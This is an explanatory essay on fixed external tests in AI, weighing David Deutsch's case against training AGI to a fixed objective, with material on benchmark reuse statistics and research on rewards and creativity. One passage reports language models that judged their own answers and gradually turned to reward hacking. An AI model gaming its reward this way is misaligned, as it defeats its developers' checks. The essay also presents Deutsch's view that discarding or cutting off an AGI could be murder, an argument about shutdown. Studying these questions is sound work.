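# Fixed External Tests in the Development and Verification of Advanced AI

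## What fixed external tests are and what they are used for

A fixed external test measures an artificial intelligence (AI) system against a criterion that someone other than the system chose beforehand. Examples include a list of mathematics problems with an answer key and a programming task that counts as solved when the system's code passes checks an engineer wrote earlier. Companies use these tests to train AI systems and compare versions, and they quote the scores when they release a product. Lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. One critic, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, argues that nobody will build a thinking machine by training a program to meet a criterion its makers chose in advance. Evaluators and regulators tend to reply that without such criteria nobody can check whether a system is competent or safe.

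### Test, criterion, fixed, external

A test consists of tasks and a criterion, the rule that turns a system's responses into a score or a verdict. The most familiar kind in AI is the benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community shares as a framework for comparing models. Each item typically pairs an input with the desired output, and the metric usually reduces the results to one number. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove used as a reference point for measuring heights.

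A test is fixed if its tasks and criterion do not change while the system attempts them, and external if someone else set them. In summer 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, began a programme of such tests, running other people's models on data that it keeps private. One of the tests in NIST's *AITE Overview* has 641 trials on the control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that confine single electrons. Its criterion is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's answers and the correct ones. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve, so "fixed" applies only to a given version of the test.

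The history of AI looks like external testing without a fixed criterion, since outsiders judged the systems but revised the criterion as they went. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the field never had an agreed definition of intelligence, and that what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard. Deutsch thinks all real inquiry works like this. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he describes objectives as ideas "created as part of the search and continually modified and improved".

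A system that checks its own answers is not using an external test. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes language models that learn from judgements in ordinary language instead of from an answer key, and in some of the experiments the model under training also acted as the judge. This worked about as well as an answer key where the researchers could compare the two. With prolonged training, however, the models gradually began reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers of the score did not intend. Stopping training early helped, and so did partly restoring the external test by mixing in a small number of answers known to be correct.

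People can also judge without a criterion. Deutsch shares the computing pioneer Alan Turing's supposition that people will know a thinking machine when they see one. They may be right, but this supposition gives no rule that anyone could write down before such a machine exists.

### How a present-day model learns and gets its scores

K2-Horizon, a family of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a convenient example because its makers published the whole process. *K2-Horizon* (2026) starts with pretraining, in which the model reads text and predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. When it guesses wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to make the right token a little more likely. The largest model went through 15.1 trillion tokens this way. Even this stage uses a fixed external criterion, though an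 odd one, since each prediction is compared with the next token of a text that another person or program had already written.

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and fluent language, and later training improves particular skills. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained separate specialist models in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and then merged them into one. Each specialist acted in a simulated or sandboxed environment, and a program called a verifier scored the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers favour rewards that a machine can verify for work such as mathematics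 and code, where an answer is right or wrong.

The checks used to train a model can be similar to those used to test it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained on 56,339 prompts containing instructions that a simple program could check, such as a length limit or a word to avoid. The 25 types of instruction came from IFEval, a published benchmark for following instructions, so the same family of checks supplied both the training reward and the final evaluation. This overlap was deliberate, since it removed one source of confusion from the experiment. If the score were used to promote a model, the overlap should be disclosed.

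The usual protection against overlap between training and test data is the held-out test, whose items are kept from the system and its developers until scoring. It grew out of the routine practice of splitting a dataset in two, training on one part and testing on the other. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the hope that the test part will act as a fresh sample and so show how the model will perform on new data. A benchmark that anyone can download provides this protection only if developers take care to keep it out of training.

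Software now does much of the grading as well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, grades the responses. This method is attractive because it lets an evaluator grade huge numbers of answers and treat every model alike.

### Steering and verifying

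People use test scores either to steer or to verify. Steering means using the score to shape the system, by training on the test, choosing between versions, or deciding what to research next. Verifying means using the score only to decide what to believe about a finished system or what to permit it to do. The test's contents don't determine which way it is used.

K2-Horizon's developers used evaluations to steer its development throughout. They chose the mix of pretraining data by predicting the benchmark scores each mix would produce at full scale. After merging the specialists, they evaluated the result, found gaps such as unfamiliar software formats, and ran another round of training to address them. Repeatedly measuring and adjusting in this way is legitimate and standard practice in engineering.

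NIST's draft guide *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the purpose of testing, evaluation, verification and validation as providing evidence that a system can meet an organisation's goals while minimising negative impacts. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, a class with extra duties.

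In practice, a test used to verify a model easily becomes one used to steer its development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between further training and tests until the model meets the desired specifications. The first run of a test may verify something, but if the model fails and is then trained on what it got wrong, the second run is part of steering. Some assurance work combines the two uses on purpose. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers the word "assurance", for continuing improvement, to "audit", which it associates with retrospective and punitive inspection. Using findings to improve the product is sensible, but the assurer then needs new test items to find out whether the fixes worked.

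### One set of 100 problems in three roles

Suppose an examiner writes 100 mathematics problems as a sample from a large pool of similar ones. A buyer wants to know what share of the whole pool a model can solve, not just its score on those 100. According to Future Ethics's summary of NIST's publication AI 800-3, evaluations often conflate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in a test, with generalized accuracy, which is performance beyond them.

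Suppose the developer first uses the problems as a training reward. The model solves 60 at first and 98 after many rounds of reward for right answers. The score of 98 shows that training succeeded at what the developer set it to do. The model may have learned methods that work across the pool, or it may have memorized 98 answers. Either would produce the same score, so its accuracy across the whole pool could be 95 percent or 60 percent.

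Now suppose that nobody trained on the problems, but the developer uses them to pick the best of 50 versions of a model. Suppose also that all 50 are equally good, each able to solve 60 percent of the pool. Each version's score will vary around 60 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 problems. If the versions' luck is independent, the best score will be about 71. The extra 11 points are due to luck and won't carry over to new problems.

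Real versions of a model are similar and tend to get the same items wrong, which reduces the effect. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the 11 points would fall to between 5 and 6. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) makes this argument in general form. If developers choose k models without looking at the n test items, the error in the scores can in theory be on the order of √(log k / n). If they use the scores to decide how to combine models, the error can be as high as the order of √(k / n). Going from 50 models to 5,000 multiplies the first quantity by about 1.5 and the second by 10. Similarity between models is one reason why errors in practice have been smaller than the second formula allows.

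The winner's score is therefore too high, though the choice of winner may still be sound if the versions really differ. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) cite replications in image recognition in which fresh data changed the absolute scores but largely preserved the models' ranking. They also stress that hiding the test items does not remove the problem. Once developers use feedback from a test to choose a model, the model is no longer independent of the test.

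The third role is certification. After the developer settles on a final version, the examiner tests it once on 100 problems that played no part in building it. A score of 71 is then an unbiased estimate of the percentage of the pool the model can solve, with a 95 percent margin running from about 62 to 80. If the pass mark is 70, a model that can solve only 60 percent of the pool has about a one in forty chance of passing. If the developer instead tries 50 independent versions of that same quality on the examiner's problems and submits the best, the chance of a pass rises to about seven in ten.

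If the same 100 problems are used in all three roles, one after the other, the certificate provides almost no evidence about the pool, because the examiner confirms only that the model can solve problems it was already rewarded for solving in training.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines training, validation and testing data by their use. Training data is for fitting a system's learnable parameters, validation data is for evaluating the trained system and tuning its learning process, and testing data is for an independent evaluation to confirm that the system performs as expected before it goes on the market.

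Even a sound test result applies only to the pool of items from which the test was drawn. NIST's *FAQs* on its own held-out tests warn readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk after release.

### Four claims that need separate answers

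Arguments about testing run together four claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

One worry about fixed tests is that they misdirect development. Deutsch has this worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. He writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that to build an AGI, programmers will have to drop the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He accepts the technique for chess engines. Goodhart's law is a more general worry that also applies to ordinary software. It holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people or systems aim at it.

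A different claim is that fixed tests cannot verify understanding. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch thinks nobody can test for general intelligence the way one tests software. A future model would convince him, though, if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. Others make the claim because they think understanding depends on a system's internal organisation or on its contact with the physical world. Nguyen compares these views with behaviourism. Behaviourists attribute understanding mainly on the basis of observable competence, so they have little reason to accept the claim.

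Another objection is that imposing such tests on a thinking being is morally wrong. Deutsch expects that any testing in the course of creating an AGI risks being "counterproductive, even immoral", and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, lists the claim that shackling an AGI's thinking is slavery among the points of a Deutsch talk. But Deutsch also says that directing a present-day AI even more narrowly towards a set goal would not harm it, and he told The Spectator that existing large language models are not the way to achieve AGI. On his own view, then, the moral objection does not apply to any system now on sale.

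The last claim is that fixed external tests are indispensable for safety. Evaluators and regulators hold versions of it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, says that a credible certificate must rest on evaluation methods that can measure what trustworthiness requires, and that established practice does not yet have them. Release testing, which developers and outsiders carry out before a model reaches the public, already influences decisions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

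Fixed tests can misdirect development and still be necessary for safety, because using a test to steer development is different from using it to verify the result. A driving test would make a poor syllabus for an aspiring racing driver, but it is still reasonable to require a pass before letting anyone onto the road. When developers know what the verifying test contains and stand to gain or lose money on the result, they will build towards it whatever the examiner intended. How far the two uses can be kept separate under that pressure is an empirical question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

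The moral claim is harder to reconcile with compulsory safety tests, at least for a machine that was a person. Deutsch would have society deal with a dangerous AGI much as it deals with dangerous people, through laws and courts. These act mostly after someone has done wrong, whereas release testing is meant to detect the danger earlier.

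## The argument that a thinking program cannot be built to a test

Deutsch has made his case in two essays and several interviews. *Creative Blocks* appeared in the magazine Aeon in 2012, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published an abridged version. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* followed in 2019 and covers testing in more detail. Both draw on Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that knowledge grows through guesswork and the correction of mistakes. Neither essay sets out the argument step by step, but it can be summarized as four premises and two conclusions.

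1. Thinking means creating explanations, which a mind does by guessing (conjecture) and then looking for faults in its guesses (criticism).
2. Explanations have no criterion of truth, and the objectives of a search for them are themselves ideas, which the searcher revises along the way.
3. Existing AI programs, such as chess engines, got better because programmers narrowed their range of options towards a fixed goal.
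4. Nobody can examine a program for thinking without a judge who thinks, and a test of disobedience is a paradox.
5. Conclusion: anyone who wants to build an AGI must give up the technique of defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it.
6. Further conclusion: any testing during the creation of an AGI "risks being counterproductive, even immoral".

Deutsch accepts that an AGI is possible. A general-purpose computer can emulate any physical process, including a brain, given enough time and memory, so some program must be able to think. The dispute is about how anyone could arrive at that program.

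### Guessing and criticising

Imitation is Deutsch's main example of everyday thinking. He argues that nobody can copy a new and complex behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. A child who learns to make a fire by watching an elder, for example, has to work out why the elder cuts a groove in the wood and puts dry kindling in it. The child's first guesses are usually wrong, so the child needs a way to correct them. Deutsch thinks Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, is not enough because it can only choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them.

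This argument applies Popper's view of science to a single mind. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society*, explain that for Popper a theory can start from a hunch or any other creative impulse. Tests and criticism can then refute it but can never prove it or even make it more probable. For example, one black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, however many white swans people have counted.

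Someone who believes in training can accept all of this and still ask why training couldn't produce a program that guesses and criticises. The premise describes what a thinking program does but leaves open how it got that ability. Reinforcement learning looks a little like Popper's scheme, since the model tries many answers and training makes unsuccessful ones rarer.

Deutsch replies that present systems lack the essential part. He told the investor Naval Ravikant, in *The Deutsch Files I*, that a thinker knows how to use the failure of a bold guess to make a better one, and that existing systems don't. His evidence included an attempt to get a picture of Socrates with the young Plato, who was a wrestler. ChatGPT drew Plato topless and muscular, and three or four further prompts failed to get it to draw him clothed. This is a fair complaint about GPT-4, the model he was using, but it is weak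 support for a general conclusion about training, which would have to hold for every system that training could ever produce.

### No criterion of truth

Deutsch writes in *Creative blocks* that the ability that distinguishes brains "cannot be specified" in the way other attributes of programs can. His example is a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. A customer who supplied a list of acceptable explanations must already have thought of every one, so a program that printed one of them would have created nothing.

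But a specification doesn't have to list the answers. A programmer could write a program that generates hypotheses and checks each one against the astronomical data, without knowing which hypotheses would pass. The lack of a criterion of truth doesn't rule out other criteria, and Popper himself says, in a passage that Velthoven and Marcus quote, that science can "find a criterion of progress" by considering how theories stand up to tests.

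A Popperian will answer that data don't rule out enough hypotheses. Indefinitely many fit any finite set of observations, and some of those explain nothing. To choose among them, people use arguments that nobody wrote down beforehand, and sometimes they change the terms of the problem. In the interview with Naval, Deutsch gives the example of Darwin, who gave the existing words "evolution", "natural" and "selection" a new meaning, so that the solution to a problem thousands of years old could be stated in a paragraph. Similarly, in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast from a software company, Deutsch said that a gardener has no fixed idea of what a garden is and conjectures what this one should be while working on it.

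The premise seems right about explanations, since no set of conditions written in advance will pick out the good ones, though a partial filter can still remove many bad ones. But Deutsch also uses it against training, where "objective" can mean either the criterion by which a trainer adjusts a program or the aim the program pursues when it runs. He gives good reasons to think that a thinker must be free to revise its own aims, but it doesn't follow that the trainer's criterion must change too. Predicting the next token is a fixed criterion, yet a model pretrained with only that criterion can continue a legal contract or an argument against its own user's opinion. Deutsch's argument depends on whether training to a fixed criterion could ever leave a program's aims as open as a person's.

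Deutsch has a bolder argument that would settle the matter if it worked. He told Naval that creativity is impossible to define, because anything that met the definition would be stuck inside a formal system. A system that knew arithmetic only to the level of Peano's postulates, the standard axioms for whole numbers, could never produce Gödel's theorem, since the theorem involves going outside the system. (Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms of this kind leaves some arithmetical statements undecided.)

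As stated, this is wrong. Logicians can code Gödel's theorem as a statement about numbers, and Peano's postulates are strong enough to prove the coded version. If the postulates are consistent, they cannot prove the particular undecided sentence that Gödel constructed. Deutsch could reply that a machine deriving the coded theorem would have no idea what it was about. That may be true, but the objection would then be that the machine lacks understanding, and the limits of formal systems would be irrelevant. His own view that the brain runs a computer program also counts against the argument, because such a program follows formal rules as strictly as a chess engine does.

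### Chess engines and narrowing

Any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, but the tree is far too large to search completely. According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from restricting the search more narrowly to branches likely to end in checkmate or at least a draw. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could refuse to play, or abandon a winning line mid-game for a more interesting one. A chess program cannot have such ideas because its designers excluded them, and Deutsch writes that this "disability is the very means by which it plays chess".

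He extends the point to all AI, but language models count against it. An untrained network produces gibberish. After pretraining to one fixed criterion, the same network can translate, write code and discuss Socrates, so in this case training to a fixed goal widened what the program could do. Even in board games, a fixed goal can lead to moves that surprise experts, as it did with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program.

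In *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether a network trained on financial history could learn to make a fortune, as an almost blank network could learn to win at Go. Deutsch thought this possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. He said that nothing less than an AGI could anticipate an idea like the smartphone, which somebody thought would be good to have when most people thought it wouldn't work.

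Deutsch's best defence is that being able to discuss many topics isn't the same as having many aims. A language model will discuss almost anything, but it does so because somebody prompted it. Deutsch once ordered ChatGPT to disobey him, and he told Naval that instead of refusing, it tried to obey without understanding what he wanted. He still finds language models useful. In the interview with Sana, he guessed that they let him write about twice as fast, and said they were going in a great direction, though one "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI.

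This is still the weakest of the four premises. It generalises from the history of a technology, and developments since 2019 are evidence against it. Training by reward does narrow a model's behaviour, often on purpose, but the most productive step in building current systems broadened it.

### Judging thought and disobedience

In Turing's test, a judge converses with a hidden person or program and tries to tell which it is, so the test needs a judge who can think. Deutsch imagines a huge online project in which a program improves its thinking through conversations with human judges until it becomes an AGI. The plan assumes that the longer a program keeps a judge unsure whether it is a person, the closer it is to being one, and Deutsch sees no reason to expect that. In the Sana interview he added that Turing wanted to show people who thought machine intelligence impossible that their view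 was inconsistent, and never meant to propose a test for AGI.

Disobedience is harder still to test. Deutsch imagines it as a compulsory school subject with a test at the end of term, where pupils would presumably get extra credit for not turning up. A pupil who disobeys the instructions is doing what the examiner wanted. Brett Hall, who took part in the Naval interview, applied the problem to software companies. He said that a future ChatGPT that refused to chat might well be an AGI, but its makers would throw it away as a failed program. Deutsch agreed and asked how anyone could test it.

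The need for a thinking judge is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because people can do the judging, as they do when they examine doctoral theses. People are too slow to mark millions of training attempts, so developers use software. Deutsch argues in *Creative Blocks* that software able to judge thinking would itself have to think, so a developer who had it would already have solved the problem. That is true of a judge of the finished ability, but a judge that can recognise small improvements in reasoning may be much easier to build than a thinker. Similarly, a person can notice that one proof has a gap and another doesn't without being able to come up with either proof.

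The paradox of testing for disobedience arises when the examiner announces that disobeying is the way to pass. An examiner could instead set an ordinary task and see whether the program declines it for a reason of its own. But if the developer then trains the program by rewarding refusals, refusing becomes another way of complying. Deutsch's paradox is therefore a strong argument against steering a program towards disobedience, but it does little to rule out verifying, by unannounced observation, that a program can disobey.

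### From dropping one technique to distrusting all testing

Even if the premises establish that training to a testable objective won't produce an AGI, the warning about "any testing" is much broader than that conclusion. A developer could drop every fixed objective and still test a program constantly, by giving it new problems and arguing with it about its answers. The points about chess engines and a criterion of truth don't count against this kind of testing.

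The warning is also in tension with Popper's view that testing is half of the method. The Decoder quotes Deutsch describing science as "seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, criticizing and testing them". He can avoid outright contradiction by distinguishing who does the testing. In the text from the Oxford Martin School, he writes that learning must be something newly created intelligences "do, and control, for themselves". On this view, a thinker learns by testing its own ideas, and an outsider's tests may interfere with that learning.

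This distinction leaves out the programmers, who are thinkers with their own conjecture that their design will produce an AGI. According to Popper, they should try to refute it, and the obvious way is to run the program and see what it does. When Sana's chief executive asked Deutsch what would be a sign of AGI, Deutsch said it would be a published theory, not something in the machine. The theory would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it. Such a theory would be excellent to have, but on Popper's account it would need testing like any other.

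Deutsch also claims that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state, without running it, what it will never think. Part of a later conversation with him, in *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), is headed "Proving Something About AGI is Inherently Impossible". If proof is unavailable, testing becomes more important, because people who want to know what an AGI will do must either watch it or trust it.

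Deutsch most likely distrusts criteria that outsiders impose on everyone more than he distrusts checking itself. A remark about biology supports this reading. When Patel asked whether risky research on pathogens should stop until laboratories met a safety standard, Deutsch called that reasonable in principle and treated better precautions as part of the same experiment. But he was "very suspicious" of making all laboratories stop and meet a criterion, because he suspected it wouldn't be appropriate and thought the right one would depend on the research. If so, the warning in his essay, which he words as an expectation about risk, is sensible advice to be careful about how a test affects the thing being tested, and is much weaker than an argument against testing.

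### Natural selection as a counterexample

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced thinkers. It preserves genes that get themselves copied, and it turned apes, which on Deutsch's view create no explanations, into people, who do. That looks like a thinking program built to a criterion that has nothing to do with thinking.

Deutsch argues that human creativity evolved because selection favoured people who could preserve their culture. He told Sana that it evolved for receiving cultural knowledge from others. An ape can copy a simple gesture but not an act with a complex purpose, whereas a person who grasps the purpose needs only a few examples. People generally assume that the benefits of innovation drove the evolution of the human brain. Deutsch objects that progress would then have taken off as soon as thinkers existed, since each innovation creates opportunities for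 others. Instead, there were hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis, in which a typical generation saw no progress and so couldn't benefit from any.

This account supports his argument in one way. If he is right, evolution never selected for innovation, so it is no precedent for building an innovator by testing for innovation. But the account also weakens his argument, because it means that selection for something as conservative as copying one's elders was enough to produce a universal ability to explain. Somebody who trains a program to predict everything people write could reasonably hope for a similar accident.

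Deutsch also believes that the crucial information lies in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and finds it plausible that a single idea stands between programmers and AGI. If so, blind natural selection produced that idea. But the genetic differences may be useless without what humans and chimpanzees share, in which case programmers would have to supply that as well.

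Natural selection differs from a fixed external test because nobody set its criterion in advance, and the traits that helped people survive and reproduce changed with the climate and the behaviour of other people. It also needed no judge. Deutsch rejects evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs and keep the best, partly because an automated Turing test would require a judge that could already think. That objection applies to breeding programs to pass a test of thinking, but not to putting them in a demanding environment and keeping those that cope.

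He considers evolving an AGI from a population of "ape-type AIs" in a virtual environment, and doesn't claim that this would fail. He objects that if the experiment succeeded it would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to do it without creating vast suffering. Nobody knows how to stop the new minds from settling into a static culture either. So natural selection is a counterexample to the strong claim that selection by a criterion can never produce a thinker, but not to the narrower claim that people can't write a test for thinking and train a program to pass it.

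Deutsch also thinks early societies used rewards and punishments to train children out of any wish to innovate, until the adults had in effect "been reduced to AIs". If so, external rewards harmed creative minds during their lives, which is a separate matter from how those minds evolved. But the evidence is mostly the lack of progress itself, which could have other causes, such as small populations. Deutsch replies that population has never been the biggest factor in progress, and compares ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time. Studies of living pupils and workers are a better guide to what rewards do to creative thought.

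### If the program is a person

The moral objection rests on a separate premise, that an AGI would be a person. Deutsch defines people by their ability to create explanations, whatever they are made of, so for him an AGI is a person by definition. On this view, "programming" an AGI that is already running would amount to educating it, and treating it like any other program would be, in the words of the Oxford Martin School text, "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny". He calls building a chess program wonderful. But he thinks it would be wrong to build an AGI with a compulsion to play chess, just as it would be wrong to bring up a child so that it could never decide for itself how to live.

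All of this applies only to programs that are people, so Deutsch exempts present-day AI. He says that giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may be weird but does Siri no harm. Someone who believes that present systems do think can't rely on that exemption.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised an objection in *How to test for AGI?*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, asking whether people might enslave AIs no more than nature has enslaved humans to their drives for sex and status. Everyone starts with inclinations they didn't choose, and few would call that slavery. Deutsch could answer with a point from *Creative Blocks*, which lists among the brain's unique abilities the understanding that obeying its own inborn instincts can be morally wrong. People can criticise their drives and sometimes overrule them. By that standard, a programmer could give an AGI a love of chess but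 must not make it unable to stop playing. The standard is workable, and it lets the programmer shape an AGI a good deal.

Deutsch's moral objection also permits some tests. Societies examine surgeons and pilots without enslaving them, though these candidates can refuse the exam, and those who fail go home unchanged. A developer whose model fails a test usually retrains or discards it, and Deutsch thinks that depriving an AGI of its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. His moral objection therefore applies mostly to what happens after a failure, which the developer could change while keeping the test.

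The objection also creates a need for some kind of test. If a program becomes a person during its development, its makers acquire duties at that point, so they need to know when this happens. With a theory of general intelligence they could tell, but nobody has one yet. Without one, they have to rely on their ability to recognise a person, which means questioning the program and studying its answers.

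### Quantum gravity and the Riemann hypothesis

In a public conversation with Deutsch on 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a sign that would settle whether a program was an AGI. He asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could also tell "its story of how it did it", including the problems it was thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...*. Its output would still look like that of a language model. Asked whether this would count, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," as reported in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

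Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. This is a good objection if AGI means, as it commonly does, a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Deutsch means something else by "general". He thinks the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, so one real act of creation would be enough to show it. The objection still applies for anyone who doubts that the ability is all or nothing.

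Altman's proposal resembles a fixed external test in that a human named the problem beforehand, but it has no fixed criterion. Physicists could require in advance that a theory reproduce the successful predictions of general relativity and quantum mechanics, but several theories might do that, and experts would have to argue about which one really explained anything. The model's story of why it chose the problem has no pass mark. It would also be hard to make into a standard exam, because a model assigned quantum gravity by an examiner would have little to say about its choice. Deutsch accepted a request for an explanation, to be judged by thinking people. This is consistent with his case against training to an objective, because he was agreeing about how to recognise an AGI, not how to make one.

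His remark about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. In the interview with Naval, he compared chatbots to pupils who practise for maths tests and get a feel for them without learning any maths. "So, if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong," he said, adding that he didn't think they would prove it or anything like it. A proof is close to an ideal fixed test. Mathematicians stated the problem in the nineteenth century, the rules of proof don't depend on who is being examined, and a computer can check each step. AI met his condition in November 2026 by proving the hypothesis.

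A defender of Deutsch could borrow an argument from the sociologist Harry Collins. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins accepts that a computer working in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, can make discoveries no human could. But he argues that frontier science needs a community of scientists who can invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. Deutsch's example of Darwin has much in common with this. However, Collins thinks a computer can solve mathematical problems in a closed space, and Deutsch chose a mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, as the one that would prove him wrong. To use Collins's argument, Deutsch would have to withdraw that concession and explain why proving the hypothesis doesn't require the understanding he once thought it did.

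## What tests and rewards do to human learning and creativity

Deutsch warns that any testing while creating an AGI risks doing harm, "just as in the education of humans". He also calls constant external rewards and punishments "poison", both for an AGI and for human creativity. His essay cites no research on pupils for either claim. Psychologists and economists have studied testing and rewards for half a century, and their results support him on some kinds of reward but not on testing in general.

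Most of the results below are differences between two groups, measured in standard deviations (d). If d is −0.4, the average person in the treated group would rank about 34th from the bottom among 100 people in the comparison group.

### Creative work under evaluation

In 1979 the psychologist Teresa Amabile had women make artworks, and some of them expected an outside evaluation. Artists rated those women's work as less creative than the others'. Amabile (1985) reports the same effect in later experiments with artistic and verbal tasks. Amabile's *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* describes an earlier randomized experiment, from 1971, in which the promise of a reward also lowered participants' creative output.

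Deutsch doesn't accept this kind of evidence, even when it favours him. In *Experimental evidence* (1997), a post to an email discussion list about education, he dismissed another of Amabile's experiments as no evidence at all, though he said he believed its conclusion was largely true. In that experiment, 72 students each wrote a poem. A third then read a list of external reasons for writing, such as making money, a third read a list of internal reasons, such as enjoying playing with words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then wrote a second poem. Twelve poets judged the second poems by students who had read the external reasons to be less creative than those by students who had read the internal ones.

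His best objection is that the students only thought about rewards and never received any. This objection doesn't apply to the artwork experiment, because the women in it actually expected to be evaluated. He also argued that the experimenters couldn't know how much outside pressure the students were already under. Perhaps some pressure helps but too much hurts, and the students were already past the best level. Random assignment makes existing pressure similar across groups on average, so an experiment can still measure the effect of adding more. But he is right that it can't show that no pressure would be best.

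Later evidence looks much like his hypothetical curve. Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian (2010), in *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity*, combined 76 experiments and found that mildly evaluative conditions increased creative performance, while highly evaluative ones decreased it. Huang and Yu, in *The double-edged sword of stress*, a more recent meta-analysis, found a similar but weaker pattern. Tests and severe social pressure significantly reduced creativity, but the slight benefit of mild pressure could have been due to chance. The harm from merely expecting an evaluation, which was Amabile's original finding, could also have been due to chance.

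The results may also depend on who took part and what they thought the reward was for. Mehta, a researcher quoted by the University of Illinois, says that most earlier research on money and creativity used children, and that the experimenters didn't specifically tell them the reward was for being creative. A child who expects a prize for finishing a drawing has a good reason to finish it quickly.

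### Rewards and interest in the task

A larger body of research deals with intrinsic motivation, or doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. In the usual experiment, researchers give people an interesting task, reward some of them for it, then stop the rewards and let everyone choose whether to continue. In the first such study with humans, in 1971, Edward Deci offered participants a dollar for each of four puzzles they completed in time.

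Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, summarize their 1999 meta-analysis of 128 such experiments. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, did another meta-analysis, of 142 randomized laboratory experiments. The table gives their estimates of how each kind of reward changed people's willingness to continue an activity after the reward stopped.

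| Reward | Deci and colleagues | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Tangible rewards, such as money or prizes | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Rewards nobody expected | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Rewards for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Rewards for completing it | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| Rewards for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Praise and other positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two reviews probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the pattern has held up through a long dispute. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in a meta-analysis that rewards don't generally reduce intrinsic motivation, and that teachers had no reason to resist incentive systems. Deci and colleagues replied that Cameron and Pierce had mixed boring tasks with interesting ones, used some unsuitable control groups, and included measurements taken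 while the reward was still on offer. Cameron and Pierce had also discarded about 20 percent of the effects as outliers, compared with about 4 percent in the later analysis by Deci's team. When Deci's team put the dull tasks back in, every harmful effect on people's behaviour remained. Cameron and colleagues published another meta-analysis in 2001 and again reached a very different conclusion.

Some evidence supports the critics' view that the harm is limited. Tangible rewards hardly changed how interesting people said they found the task (−0.07), and Lehtivuori found that rewards for good performance slightly increased reported interest. In 42 workplace samples, he found no reliable link between performance pay and intrinsic motivation. The correlation was 0.05 but varied greatly between studies, and it was slightly negative (−0.10) where employees saw the pay as controlling. However, the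 workplace studies were observational, and employees who dislike working for bonuses may have chosen other jobs.

Interest and creativity are different, so a d of −0.4 in the table does not mean that the quality of people's ideas fell by that much. But a loss of interest probably matters in the long run. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis covering more than 200,000 people, found that intrinsic motivation is a medium to strong predictor of performance.

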